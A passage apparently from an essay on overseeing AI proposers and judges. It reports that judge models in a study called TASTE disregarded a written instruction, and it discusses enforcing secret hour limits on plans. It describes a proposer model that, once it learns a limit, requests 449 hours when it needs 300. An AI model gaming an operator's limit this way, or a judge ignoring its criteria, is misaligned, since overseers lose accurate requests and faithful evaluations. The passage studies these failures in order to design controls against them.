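Judges do not always follow written criteria. The scoring guide in *TASTE* included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did so anyway. When both proposals answered the same question, that question seemed to drive 42% of the models' justifications. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though the test covered only 18 pairs. As with earlier scores, removing distracting material seems to work better than telling a model to ignore it.

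Limits are easier to enforce, because a program can reject any plan above 450 hours without consulting a judge. This stops an inflated request as reliably as a rival plan for 450 hours would, and it works even if all the available models produce similar plans. But the limit can become an anchor, as caps on damages did in the experiments that Englich describes, and a proposer that learns the limit will request 449 hours when it needs 300. Keeping the limit secret until the plans are submitted prevents this, at least until the proposer has had enough plans rejected to infer it.

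A rival plan for 450 hours is also some evidence that 450 hours is enough, whereas a reviewer who knows little about the experiment may set a limit far too low. An operator can check a limit before enforcing it by having independent models plan the job. If three of them find no way to do the work in under 550 hours, a 450-hour limit would have blocked an honest request.
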